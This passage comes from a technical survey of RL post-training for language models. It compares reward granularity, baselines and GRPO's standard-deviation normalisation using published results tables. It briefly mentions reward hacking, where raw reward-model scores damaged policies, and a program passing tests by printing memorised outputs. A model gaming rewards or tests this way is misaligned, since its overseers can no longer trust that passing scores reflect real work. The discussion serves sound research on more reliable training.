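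The last experiment trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO on 60,000 prompts, using the four public reward models, two KL coefficients and three runs per setting. Across three benchmarks this gives 24 comparisons. Clustering did better by more than one standard deviation in ten, and the paper counts none as significantly worse. On MATH, where the untrained model scored 47.2%, the average accuracies were:

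| Reward model | Raw, β = 0.01 | Clustered, β = 0.01 | Raw, β = 0.05 | Clustered, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 48.0 | 49.6 | 51.9 | 52.6 |
| Skywork V2 | 50.1 | 47.8 | 51.6 | 33.4 |
| GRM | 39.5 | 45.9 | 48.5 | 49.0 |
| ArmoRM | 19.1 | 38.0 | 20.8 | 45.1 |

The largest gains came where training on raw scores had damaged the model, so clustering seems to work mainly by protecting against reward hacking. It did not always succeed, since the 33.4 for Skywork V2 includes a run that failed badly and counts as "not worse" only because the three runs differed so much. All the experiments used GRPO, which enlarges small differences in score, and clustering might help less with an algorithm that does not.

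### Four points or ten

Garg, Zhang and colleagues (*CoRPO*, 2025) also found an advantage in coarser scores. They trained Qwen3-8B to judge pairs of solutions to coding or mathematics problems. The model rated both solutions, and its reward depended on how far it rated the correct one above the other. One version used four ratings (−2, −1, 1 and 2), and the other used whole numbers from 0 to 10.

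| | Finer scale | Four ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, training domain | 37% | 56% |
| At least one of 16 attempts correct, training domain | 85% | 83% |
| Average accuracy, other domain | 50% | 53% |
| At least one of 16 attempts correct, other domain | 82% | 82% |

The coarser scale made the judge more reliable without increasing the share of problems it could solve at least once. Garg and colleagues attribute this to the weak gradients that small amounts of partial credit produce. But the scale also changed what the policy had to write, and choosing among four ratings may be easier to learn. The comparison is therefore better evidence for coarse ratings on this task than for coarse rewards in general.

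The same paper shows how graded rewards can reinforce failures. In one group the average reward was −1.125, so a wrong judgment with a reward of −1 received a positive advantage of 0.125. In one early training batch, 18% of the answers were failures with positive advantages. This cannot happen with a pass/fail reward and a group-mean baseline, because no failure scores above the mean.

### How a mediocre answer stalls learning

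Reinforcing a mediocre answer is harmless if it leads to better ones, but it can also block them. Shang and colleagues analyse this with a policy in which each answer has its own logit. Under exact gradients and very small steps, the logit z of an answer y changes at the rate:

dz/dt = π(y) · (r(y) − V)

Here π(y) is the answer's current probability and V is the policy's mean reward. An answer becomes more likely when its reward is above the mean, but how fast its probability rises also depends on how likely it already is.

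In their simulations, the best answer earns 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. Suppose the policy starts with 1% probability on the best answer, 20% on the mediocre one and 1% on each of 79 bad ones. The mean reward is then −0.62. The best answer's logit rises at a rate of 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016, and the mediocre one's at 0.20 × 1.42 = 0.284, about 18 times as fast. Because probabilities must add up to one, the mediocre answer's faster rise makes the best answer less likely from the first step.

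Now suppose the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1. Only the best answer then scores above the mean, and probability flows straight to it. Following the equation for 59 units of training time gives:

| | Best answer | Mediocre answer | Bad answers | True mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1% | 20% | 79% | −0.62 |
| Correct rewards | 0.02% | 98.9% | 1.1% | 0.78 |
| Mediocre answer scored −1 | 90% | 1% | 9% | 0.82 |

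The wrong score produces a higher true reward only later in training. After 52 units of training time, the true mean reward is 0.78 with the correct rewards and 0.11 with the wrong one, so a developer who compared the two runs then would make the wrong choice. The policy trained with the correct rewards has almost stopped changing by that point, because nearly all its answers earn 0.8. Shang and colleagues prove that the correct rewards can delay further improvement for an arbitrarily long time if the best answer starts out improbable enough.

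The result changes when answers share features, so that raising one answer's logit also moves another's. If the mediocre and best answers have similar features, learning the mediocre one need not block the best. If their features oppose each other, the delay grows, and the policy may never reach the best answer. The value of partial credit therefore depends largely on how much a partly correct answer has in common with the best one. A program that passes nine of ten tests may need only one correction, but it may also have passed them by printing memorised outputs, which may not help the model learn to write a correct program.

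The analysis also shows which scoring errors do little harm. An answer that scores below the policy's mean loses probability, so its exact score seldom matters. Errors on answers that the policy almost never writes barely affect training either. A mediocre score for a bad answer can do more damage if the policy writes that answer often, because learning can stall at that answer.

Shang and colleagues use the first of these points to define harm-aware accuracy. Ordinary accuracy counts an error whenever the rejected answer outscores the preferred one. Harm-aware accuracy does not count this as an error if the rejected answer still scores below the policy's mean reward. It usually predicted training gains better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with those gains stayed below 0.4. Giving more weight to probable answers did not consistently help. A developer can therefore use the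 measure to rule out some reward models, but not to pick the best one.

### Partial credit for two constraints

To test the effect on a language model, Shang and colleagues added two writing constraints, such as starting the response with a verb, to ordinary prompts. Every prompt in a dataset had the same two constraints. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO, using either a reward that gave 0.5 for each constraint met or one that gave 1 only if the response met both.

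When the model initially met one constraint much more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward could lead it to learn both. When the model met the two constraints about equally often, both rewards tended to work well.

However, in some cases with very unequal starting rates, the model learned both constraints quickly with partial credit but failed to learn with the all-or-nothing reward. Starting rates alone are therefore not enough to predict the outcome.

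A simple calculation helps explain why. Let a be the chance of meeting the easier constraint and b the chance of meeting the harder one, and suppose the policy can adjust each without affecting the other. The gradient for the harder constraint is 0.5 · b(1 − b) with partial credit and a · b(1 − b) with all-or-nothing scoring. All-or-nothing scoring therefore gives the harder constraint a larger gradient only if the policy already meets the easier one more than half the time, and even then the gradient is at most twice as large.

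Partial credit should thus eventually teach independent constraints. If the policy learns only the easier one, the two probably interact. For example, the policy may settle on a style of answer that meets the easier constraint but makes the harder one difficult to meet. Noise from a rare second constraint could also contribute.

### Whether credit for each step is worth its cost

Another kind of finer reward scores the steps within an answer. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) used 1,668 training runs on six small models to examine whether this is worth the computation it takes. Their main method cuts each solution at five points and has the model finish it several times from each cut. The share of correct endings estimates the chance of success from that point, and each segment's reward is the change in that chance over the segment.

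With four continuations per cut, the continuations used 91% of all generated tokens. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, ordinary GRPO made 584 updates with the tokens that this method needed for 50. The difference in accuracy on MATH depended on what the two runs had in common:

| Comparison | Step-level credit minus ordinary GRPO |
|---|---|
| Equal number of updates | +1.5 points |
| Equal generated tokens | −14.3 points |
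| Equal training time | −7.8 points |

In the last row, both runs stop at the training time that step-level credit needed to use up its tokens. Singh and colleagues also gave four versions of step-level credit as much training time as ordinary GRPO needed for its full token budget, and none of them beat GRPO. The closest two were 1.1 points behind on average, and for one of those the difference could have been due to chance.

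These results are not evidence against partial credit that requires no extra tokens, such as credit for each test a program passes, because the test results already show how many passed. A finer reward that needs more generation or more calls to a large judge is worth using only if it works better than a simpler reward with the same compute used for more updates. Step-level credit might also help more on long tasks than on these solutions, which had at most 768 tokens.

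The study also found that doubling the learning rate of ordinary GRPO on Qwen3-0.6B raised accuracy by 1.9 points, which is a reason for caution about small gains from any reward design. Reward dithering, for example, gained 1.7 points on GSM8K, and a better-tuned baseline might have gained as much.

### Choosing from the starting success rates

The answers that a developer samples to measure reward spread also show how often the starting policy fully succeeds and how often it meets each part of the task. The table gives a reasonable first choice for groups of 16 answers. The cut-offs are rough, and no study has tested them directly.

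| Starting policy | First choice of reward |
|---|---|
| Fully succeeds at least 10% of the time | Pass/fail |
| Fully succeeds 1% to 10% of the time | Pass/fail with larger groups, or a short trial against partial credit |
| Fully succeeds less than 1% of the time, and meets the parts at similar rates | Partial credit |
| Fully succeeds less than 1% of the time, and meets one part much more often | Partial credit at first, then pass/fail |
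| Almost never meets any part | Supervised warm-up, hints or easier prompts |

As calculated earlier, only about a fifth of such groups tie at a success rate of 10%, but most do at 1%. At 10%, pass/fail therefore gives enough signal without rewarding mediocre answers.

With partial credit, the developer should track the success rate for each part separately, because the average reward will rise even if only the easier part improves. Once full successes are common enough, switching to pass/fail removes the reward for stopping halfway. The test-by-test training of Qwen3-4B-Instruct described earlier made this switch after 100 steps. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) recommends a similar order, with partial credit when the reward is stuck at zero, then rewards that depend on correctness if the policy starts to exploit the extra components.

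Where only a reward model or judge can score the answers, the reward should have as many levels as that scorer can reliably distinguish. A developer can check this by collecting pairs of policy answers that people consider equally good and measuring the gaps between their scores. If those gaps are about as large as the gaps between good and bad answers, it makes sense to merge nearby scores. The check is worth repeating as the policy improves, because more of its answers will be equally good and more of the remaining variance in scores will come from the scorer's errors.

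## Choosing a baseline to reduce gradient noise

Even when a reward separates good answers from bad ones, training estimates the policy gradient from a few sampled answers, and that estimate can be mostly noise. Subtracting a baseline from the reward can remove much of the noise without changing the average update.

### Why the average does not change

Subtracting b from every reward for a prompt changes the expected gradient by −b times the average of ∇ log π, which is zero because probabilities add up to one:

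E[ b · ∇ log π(y | x) ] = b · Σ π(y | x) · ∇π(y | x) / π(y | x) = b · ∇ Σ π(y | x) = b · ∇1 = 0

The sums run over all possible answers. We can take b outside the sum only if it does not depend on the answer whose reward it adjusts. It may depend on the prompt, on rewards from earlier steps or on other answers to the same prompt.

In the earlier example with two equally likely answers and rewards of 11 and 10, a baseline of 10.5 cuts the variance of the gradient estimate from 27.6 to zero.

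### The baseline with the least noise

Write g for ∇ log π(y | x). The least noisy baseline follows in three steps.

1. The estimate from one answer is (r − b)·g. Its variance is E[(r − b)²‖g‖²] − ‖∇J‖², where ∇J is the true gradient.
2. Only the first term contains b. Setting its derivative to zero gives E[(r − b)‖g‖²] = 0.
3. Solving for b gives b* = E[‖g‖² · r] / E[‖g‖²].

The optimal baseline is therefore an average of the rewards, with each answer weighted by the squared length of its gradient. The standard references for this result are Weaver and Tao (2001), *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning*, and Greensmith, Bartlett and Baxter (2004), *Variance Reduction Techniques for Gradient Estimates in Reinforcement Learning*. The 2001 conference version by Greensmith and colleagues also shows that a worse baseline raises the variance by a weighted squared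 distance from the optimum. For a single prompt, the extra variance is E[‖g‖²]·(b − b*)². In the example, this is 0.25 × 10.5² ≈ 27.6, which is all of the variance.

Most training software subtracts the mean reward, which is optimal only if the gradient's length is unrelated to the reward. With two answers and rewards of 1 and 0, the two baselines can be far apart:

| Probability of better answer | Mean reward | Optimal baseline | Noise without baseline | Noise with mean as baseline |
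|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.24 |

Noise here means the standard deviation of the gradient estimate from one answer. When the better answer has a probability of 0.9, subtracting the mean reward makes the estimate eight times noisier than subtracting nothing. This happens because the rare failure has a much longer gradient than the common success, and the mean baseline gives that failure a large negative advantage. A language model's answers contain many tokens, so the link between reward and gradient length is probably weaker, and the mean is usually a better choice than this example suggests.

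### Bias and cost of the practical choices

Nobody knows the true mean reward for a prompt, so every method has to estimate it.

| Baseline | Bias | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Learned value network | None from the baseline itself, but PPO usually adds some | A second network, often as large as the policy |
| Group mean | Gradient too short by a factor of 1 − 1/G | G answers per prompt |
| Leave-one-out mean | None | G answers per prompt |
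| Running estimate per prompt | None, if it leaves out the current reward | Initial sampling, and estimates that go out of date |

A value network makes each prediction before the policy picks the next token, so using that prediction as the token's baseline does not bias the gradient. Bias can come from generalised advantage estimation, PPO's usual way of estimating advantages, which can replace part of the observed outcome with the network's later predictions. If those predictions are wrong, the average gradient is wrong too.

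The group mean breaks the independence rule because it includes the reward of the answer it adjusts. For a group of G answers, the reward minus the group mean equals (1 − 1/G) times the reward minus the mean of the others. The expected gradient therefore points in the right direction but is 25% too short with four answers and 6% too short with 16. If all groups have the same size, a higher learning rate corrects this exactly, so the choice between the group mean and the leave-one-out mean hardly matters. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which has larger effects that the next section covers.

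The leave-one-out mean is noisy because it averages the rewards of only G − 1 answers. This noise raises the variance of each advantage by a third when G is 4 and by 7% when G is 16.

Other methods avoid both large groups and a value network. ReMax generates one extra answer by always picking the most likely token, and uses that answer's reward as the baseline. REINFORCE++ subtracts the average reward of the whole batch. This adds almost no computation, but *BASIS* (2026) points out that the batch average may be far from the mean for a given prompt. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* estimates the value from the policy's internal states, and keeps the gradient unbiased by taking each answer's baseline from a different, independently sampled answer.

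### Weighting answers by gradient length

Computing the optimal baseline exactly requires the gradient length of every sampled answer, which normally means a separate backward pass through the model for each. *On-Policy RL with Optimal Reward Baseline* (Hao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) avoids these passes by assuming that the gradients of different tokens are roughly orthogonal and similar in size. The squared gradient length for an answer is then proportional to its number of tokens, so the baseline becomes the mean reward with each answer weighted by its token count. If one correct answer has 1,000 tokens and three wrong ones have 3,000 each, with rewards of 1 for correct and 0 for wrong, this baseline is 0.1, while the ordinary mean is 0.25.

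This baseline also includes the answer's own reward, which shrinks each advantage by the answer's share of the group's tokens. The resulting bias reduces the weight of long answers more than that of short ones. Leaving the answer out of its own baseline would remove this bias.

Hao and colleagues compared their method with GRPO on mathematics problems, using eight answers per question and updating only on fresh samples in both runs. Their method's average accuracy was 68.5% on AIME 2024, compared with 68.0% for GRPO, and 50.0% on AIME 2025, compared with 50.2%. It solved 85.3% of AIME 2025 problems at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 81.3% for GRPO, a difference of about one problem out of 30. The GRPO run also divided by the standard deviation of the rewards, so these small differences may not come from the baseline. In a separate experiment, GRPO's accuracy rose by about two points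 on each AIME set when it used only fresh samples instead of reusing each batch for two updates.

Huang, Sheng and Zheng (2025), in *Variance-Aware Baselines and Adaptive Learning Rates for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, weight by the squared gradient length itself and leave each answer out of its own baseline. They also show that, with a KL penalty, the optimal baseline averages the reward minus the penalty for each answer. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base for up to 285 steps at a fixed learning rate and measured the noise-to-signal ratio, the gradient's variance divided by its squared length:

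| Method | Noise-to-signal ratio | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 17,400 | 81.1% | 69.4% | 52.5% |
| ReMax | 16,300 | 82.4% | 70.8% | 45.0% |
| RLOO | 16,700 | 83.9% | 70.6% | 47.5% |
| GRPO | 14,300 | 85.6% | 70.2% | 52.5% |
| Gradient-weighted baseline | 13,400 | 85.9% | 71.8% | 55.0% |

The weighted baseline lowers the ratio by 20% compared with RLOO, about as much as sampling 25% more answers would, but by only 6% compared with GRPO. The accuracy gains over GRPO are also small. The 2.5-point gain on AMC 2023, another mathematics competition, is one problem out of 40.

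Huang and colleagues then set the learning rate according to the gradient's signal-to-noise ratio. If S is this ratio and N is the number of prompts in the batch, the learning rate is proportional to N·S/(1 + N·S), so noisy batches produce smaller steps. This rule raised accuracy to 87.2% on GSM8K and 57.5% on AMC 2023, but lowered it from 25.7% to 24.6% on OlympiadBench, a set of harder problems. It also matched or improved the results of RLOO, ReMax and GRPO when each kept its own baseline.

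### A different baseline for each token

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Optimal Token Baseline*, dispute the use of answer length. In their measurements, answers of equal length had very different gradient lengths, and within a group the longer answers tended to have shorter gradients. They estimate the squared gradient length of a token from the model's output probabilities alone:

w = 1 − 2π(y) + Σ π(v)²

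Here π(y) is the probability of the chosen token, and the sum is over every token v in the vocabulary. A token chosen with probability 0.99 has a weight of at most 0.0002, while a token chosen from two equally likely options has a weight of 0.5. At each position, the baseline is the average reward of the group, with each answer weighted by the sum of its w values so far. An answer with many uncertain choices so far therefore counts more in the baseline, and the advantage changes from token to token even though the reward arrives only at the end.

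The baseline is optimal only under approximations. The derivation assumes that the gradients of different tokens in an answer tend to point the same way, whereas Hao and colleagues assume that they are orthogonal. It also assumes that the answers in a group have similar gradient lengths over their remaining tokens. A version that ignored earlier tokens performed worse, which gives the first assumption some support.

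Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base to solve mathematics problems directly and Qwen2.5-7B to solve them with the help of Python, with 16 answers per prompt. The best scores during training were:

| Method | AIME 2024, direct | MATH-500, direct | AIME 2024, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 31.4% | 90.5% | 27.6% |
| RLOO | 29.0% | 90.6% | 25.0% |
| Length-weighted baseline | 35.3% | 93.3% | 29.9% |
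| Gradient-weighted baseline, one per answer | 33.1% | 90.8% | 30.6% |
| Optimal Token Baseline | 37.3% | 93.4% | 41.5% |

These differences are much larger than those in the other two studies, probably because the competing runs collapsed. With Python, all the methods in the table except the token baseline broke down within about 100 steps, after a sudden surge in gradient size. The token baseline stayed stable and performed about as well with four answers per prompt as with 32, using about two-thirds fewer tokens. Noise reduction seems to help most when a run would otherwise fail.

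The ranking of the baselines does not fully match the theory. The length-weighted baseline beat the gradient-weighted one on three of the four benchmarks for direct answers, even though Li and colleagues had found that length predicts gradient size poorly.

### A running estimate for each prompt

Xu and Ding (2025), in *Single-stream Policy Optimization*, sample one answer per prompt and remember how the policy did on that prompt before. For pass/fail rewards, the method stores a discounted count of successes and failures, and the baseline is the share of successes:

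1. Before training, sample eight answers to each prompt to get a starting estimate.
2. When the prompt comes up again, subtract the stored estimate from the new reward.
3. Multiply both counts by a factor that gets smaller the more the policy has changed since it last saw the prompt, then add the new result.

The order matters, because updating the estimate first would make the baseline depend on the answer it adjusts.

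On Qwen3-8B with Python, the method averaged 56.0% accuracy over five mathematics competitions, compared with 55.7% for GRPO. The gain was larger with majority voting over 32 answers, from 60.4% to 63.8%. The method also normalises advantages over the whole batch and picks prompts of medium difficulty more often, so the gains are only partly due to the baseline.

The baseline cut the variance of the learning signal by nearly 50% compared with raw rewards. Even a perfect estimate of each prompt's mean reward would leave some variance, because it removes only the differences between prompts. The policy learns from the remaining differences between answers to the same prompt.

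Sampling one answer per prompt also avoids waiting for the slowest answer in a group. In a simulation of tasks with many tool calls, Xu and Ding collected a batch of 24 attempts in 112 seconds, compared with 486 seconds for groups, but they started 48 attempts and kept the first 24 to finish. In real training this would favour quick attempts, and no baseline corrects that bias.

### What a baseline cannot do

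In Xu and Ding's GRPO run, the share of answers in zero-variance groups rose from about 60% to over 80%. A running estimate gives such answers non-zero advantages, but these carry no signal if every answer the policy can write to a prompt fails. With a stored estimate of 0.1, each failure gets an advantage of −0.1, and the update lowers the probability of whichever failure the policy sampled. Over many samples these updates cancel, because each multiplies ∇ log π by the same constant, and ∇ log π averages to zero under the policy.

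If the policy passes 1% of the time, there is some signal, but the leave-one-out mean captures it too. Most groups contribute nothing and the occasional group with both passes and failures contributes a lot, so the gradient is correct on average. A running estimate can reduce the noise and the wasted computation without changing the expected gradient.

### Equal noise, different policies

Variance depends on the squared distance from the optimal baseline, so a baseline that is too low by some amount is exactly as noisy as one that is too high by the same amount. They can still train different policies. Take two equally likely answers with rewards of 1 and 0, where the optimal baseline is 0.5:

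| Baseline | Update after drawing the better answer | Update after drawing the worse answer | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | +0.75 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | −0.25 | +0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

A positive update makes the better answer more likely. With the low baseline, every draw makes the drawn answer more likely, even if it is the worse one, so a few draws of the worse answer can lead the policy to draw it more and more often. The high baseline makes an answer less likely each time it is drawn, so the policy keeps drawing both.

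In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) tested this on a policy with three actions and rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. They used natural policy gradient, which in this setting divides each update by the probability of the sampled action. Some of the 15 runs with a baseline 0.5 below the minimum-variance baseline settled permanently on the action worth 0.7, as did some runs with the minimum-variance baseline itself. With a baseline 0.5 above it, every run reached the best action, though sometimes more slowly. They prove that a policy trained with the minimum-variance baseline can settle on the second-best action, and that one trained with a noisier baseline between the best and second-best rewards is certain to reach the best action.

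*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (Mei et al., 2022) explains that the mean reward works well as a baseline for the same algorithm because it keeps the policy from committing to one action too quickly. Noise reduction cannot be the reason, since the variance of the updates is unbounded with or without the baseline. Without a baseline, if the policy keeps sampling one mediocre action, that action's probability approaches one exponentially fast, and the policy may never try another. With the mean as baseline, the action's advantage shrinks as its probability approaches one. The chance of trying something else then falls no faster than 1/t after t updates, which is slow enough that the policy eventually samples every action again. This can take a long time. In one simulation with very noisy rewards, the policy took about 8 million updates to leave an action worth 0.95 for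 one worth 0.97.

These proofs do not apply directly to language models, which developers train with ordinary gradients, usually with clipping and Adam. For ordinary gradients with two actions, Chung and colleagues prove that the policy reaches the better action, but in their experiments a low baseline could keep it near the worse one for a long time. *Zero Collapse* (2026) also reports that baselines help only to a limited extent when rewards drop suddenly to zero. With plain gradient descent, a baseline kept the reward high more consistently at a learning rate of 0.00001, but did not prevent failures at 0.0001. The baseline made much less difference with adaptive step sizes.

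For pass/fail rewards, any baseline between 0 and 1 reinforces successes and discourages failures, so the usual choices differ mainly in how strongly they do each. With graded rewards, the baseline also determines whether a mediocre answer is reinforced when the policy samples it, which is why Garg and colleagues object to using the group mean for such rewards. But a valid baseline doesn't change the expected gradient, so it cannot fix the stall at a mediocre answer described in the previous section, which occurs even with exact gradients.

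Gradient noise is measured for one update from one policy, but the baseline also affects which answers the policy samples later. A developer comparing baselines should therefore run each with several random seeds and the same number of generated tokens, and compare final quality as well as noise. The developer should also track entropy, because a fast early drop can mean that the policy has settled on the answers it happened to sample first. If the training run already samples several answers per prompt, the leave-one-out mean is a sensible default. A running estimate suits long tasks with very uneven completion times, and a token-level baseline is worth trying if gradient spikes repeatedly end the run.

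## Dividing by the standard deviation of the group

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Unlike the choice of baseline, this changes how much each prompt counts, and therefore the quantity that training maximises.

### The update for pass/fail rewards

Suppose k of the G answers in a group are correct, with rewards of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. The mean reward is k/G and the standard deviation is √(k(G − k))/G. Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, give the resulting advantages:

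A(correct) = √((G − k)/k), A(wrong) = −√(k/(G − k))

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out the update that follows. We write g₊ for the average of ∇ log π over the correct answers and g₋ for its average over the wrong ones.

1. The k correct answers together contribute k · √((G − k)/k) · g₊, which equals √(k(G − k)) · g₊.
2. The G − k wrong answers together contribute −√(k(G − k)) · g₋, by the same arithmetic.
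3. Averaging over all G answers gives the update √(k(G − k))/G · (g₊ − g₋).

With the division, the factor in front of the contrast g₊ − g₋ is the group's standard deviation. Bay and Yearick call this the group-standard-deviation identity, and it holds exactly for any model at the first update on a fresh batch. Without the division, the factor is the group's variance, k(G − k)/G².

For groups of eight, the numbers are:

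| Correct answers | Advantages with division (correct, wrong) | Factor with division | Advantages without division (correct, wrong) | Factor without division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65, −0.38 | 0.331 | +0.875, −0.125 | 0.109 |
| 2 | +1.73, −0.58 | 0.433 | +0.75, −0.25 | 0.188 |
| 4 | +1, −1 | 0.5 | +0.5, −0.5 | 0.25 |
| 7 | +0.38, −2.65 | 0.331 | +0.125, −0.875 | 0.109 |

An evenly split group has the largest factor with or without the division. The division lowers the ratio of its factor to that of a group with one success from 2.3 to 1.5, which narrows the gap between prompts of medium difficulty and very hard or very easy ones.

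### The arcsine objective

Without the division, the expected gradient for a prompt points along ∇p, where p is the policy's pass rate on that prompt, so training raises the average pass rate. In a very large group the standard deviation approaches √(p(1 − p)), and the GRPO gradient becomes:

∇p / √(p(1 − p)) = ∇ [ 2 · arcsin(√p) ]

The equality follows from the chain rule, because the derivative of 2·arcsin(√p) with respect to p is 1/√(p(1 − p)). *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves the same result. So with large groups, GRPO maximises the average of 2·arcsin(√p) instead of the average of p.

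This function is steepest near 0 and 1. Raising a pass rate from 1% to 6% adds 0.29 to it, while raising one from 50% to 55% adds only 0.10. Both objectives reach their maximum when the policy solves every prompt, but an update that helps on one prompt and hurts on another can improve one objective and worsen the other. For example, raising one prompt's pass rate from 50% to 54% while lowering another's from 5% to 3% increases the average pass rate but reduces the arcsine objective.

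Real groups are small, which weakens the effect considerably. The table shows how much a small gain in pass rate counts, relative to the same gain at a pass rate of 50%:

| Pass rate | No division | Division, groups of 8 | Division, very large groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% or 90% | 1 | 1.25 | 1.67 |
| 5% or 95% | 1 | 1.33 | 2.29 |
| 1% or 99% | 1 | 1.41 | 5.03 |

At a pass rate of 1%, most groups of eight contain no success and contribute nothing. A group that does contain one has an observed pass rate of at least 12.5%, so GRPO divides by at least 0.33, although the true standard deviation is only 0.10. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) proves that, for groups of size G, the weight on ∇p always lies between 2(G − 1)/G and √(G − 1), or between 1.75 and 2.65 for groups of eight. The observed pass rate in mixed groups also distorts the advantages, and *Your Group-Relative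 Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that dividing by the standard deviation rescales this distortion without removing it.

Dividing by the standard deviation can change the weight of one mixed group relative to another by a factor of at most G/(2√(G − 1)), which is 1.5 for groups of 8, 2.1 for groups of 16 and 4.0 for groups of 64. Increasing the group size therefore also moves the objective closer to the arcsine.

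Bay and Yearick estimated the effect on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with measured pass rates for Llama-3.1-8B. With very large groups, if prompts differed only in pass rate, those below 10% or above 90% would supply 13.9% of the gradient without dividing by the standard deviation and 24.7% with it. In a simulation with groups of eight, the shares were 14.3% and 17.0%.

The same simulation followed 6,000 artificial prompts, each with its own one-parameter policy, for 150 steps. GRPO raised the average pass rate on the hardest quarter of prompts to 99%, compared with 88% without the division. Part of that gap may come from larger steps, since dividing by a standard deviation of at most 0.5 at least doubles every update.

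### Difficulty bias or adaptive step size

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, object to this reweighting, which they call a question-level difficulty bias. Their goal is to maximize the plain expected reward, with a rule-based check and no KL penalty, and any weight that depends on a prompt's difficulty departs from that goal. Their method, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO done right"), removes the division by the standard deviation. It also removes the division of each answer's loss by its length, which had weakened the penalty on long wrong answers.

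Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached 43.3% accuracy on AIME 2024 after 27 hours of training with Dr. GRPO on eight A100 chips. Compared with GRPO, Dr. GRPO kept wrong answers from growing ever longer and maintained accuracy. But one would expect this benefit from removing the division by length, and Dr. GRPO removes the division by the standard deviation at the same time. The case against dividing by the standard deviation therefore rests mainly on the mathematics of the objective.

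Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, defend dividing by the standard deviation as a way to choose step sizes. Their argument is based on curvature, which is how fast the gradient changes as the weights move. A long step overshoots where curvature is high, so a standard rule sets the step size to one divided by the curvature.

With rewards of 1 and 0, the two-answer policy has gradient p(1 − p). The derivative of that gradient is p(1 − p)(1 − 2p), so the curvature never exceeds the reward variance, which is also p(1 − p). Ge and colleagues prove a similar bound for a log-linear policy, whose logits are weighted sums of fixed features. The objective is therefore nearly flat on prompts with a pass rate near 0 or 1, and the policy can safely take longer steps on them. GRPO divides by the square root of the variance, which gives shorter steps than dividing by the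 variance itself. This is useful because a long step can carry the policy out of the flat region.

Their convergence theorem for GRPO makes several assumptions:

- Each question has exactly one correct answer.
- The gradients and reward variances are exact.
- The gradients of different prompts are orthogonal, so that a step on one prompt leaves the pass rates on all the others unchanged.

Under these conditions, each method has a proven upper bound on the squared gradient after a given number of steps. GRPO's bound is C times the bound for the method that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, where C is 2.5 times the average reward standard deviation over prompts and steps. GRPO therefore has the better guarantee if C is below 1, that is, if the average standard deviation is below 0.4. In three training runs, C ended at 0.28, 0.45 and 0.47.

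A better upper bound does not prove faster learning. The theorem also measures progress by how small the gradient gets, but the gradient is small both on prompts the policy always solves and on prompts it never solves. Orthogonality also rules out the case where a difficulty bias would matter most. If no prompt interferes with any other, the policy never has to give up performance on one prompt to improve on another, and both objectives lead to the same result. In the paper's measurements, gradients were nearly orthogonal at the start of training but became increasingly coupled.

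To avoid the assumption, Ge and colleagues propose IS-GRPO, which keeps the division but samples each prompt with probability proportional to its reward standard deviation. Sampling medium-difficulty prompts more often cancels the reweighting, so the expected update points along the gradient of the average pass rate.

They compared the methods using groups of eight and three training runs per setting. The 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on GSM8K, and the 7-billion-parameter model on MATH problems of which it already solved 68%. Final accuracies were:

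| Division by | 1.5B, easier GSM8K | 1.5B, harder GSM8K | 1.5B, MATH level 2 | 7B, training prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group standard deviation | 97.2% | 87.1% | 58.3% | 85.9% |
| Batch standard deviation | 96.1% | 85.3% | 55.7% | 85.4% |
| Nothing | 95.1% | 84.2% | 54.1% | 86.1% |
| Group standard deviation, with IS-GRPO sampling | not run | not run | not run | 87.1% |

For the smaller model, dividing by the group standard deviation was best on all three tests, even though every method used the learning rate that suited no division. The gap appeared in the middle of training, when pass rates had spread out across prompts. For the larger model, the first three methods ended within 0.7 points of one another, which is about how much results varied between runs. Ge and colleagues say this is because the model already solved most prompts and had similar pass rates on the rest. In a single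 7B run on harder problems, group division scored about two points higher on the AMC competition than batch division and about six points higher than no division.

### Results from other groups

Other direct comparisons don't settle the dispute in either direction.

*Magistral* (2025), the report on Mistral's reasoning model, compared the same three options and found no significant difference in accuracy or answer length. It still adopted a standard deviation taken over a minibatch, citing the difficulty bias. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) found that the batch standard deviation worked clearly better than the group standard deviation on the Qwen3 base models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. It attributed this to smaller gradients, which prevent excessive updates. If that is right, a lower learning rate might have helped the group version just as much.

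In October 2026, *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* compared variants of GRPO on GSM8K with a 1-billion-parameter model. After 80 steps, two Dr. GRPO runs reached 52.9% and 54.4%, and standard GRPO reached 52.6%. These two runs differed from each other by about as much as they differed from standard GRPO.

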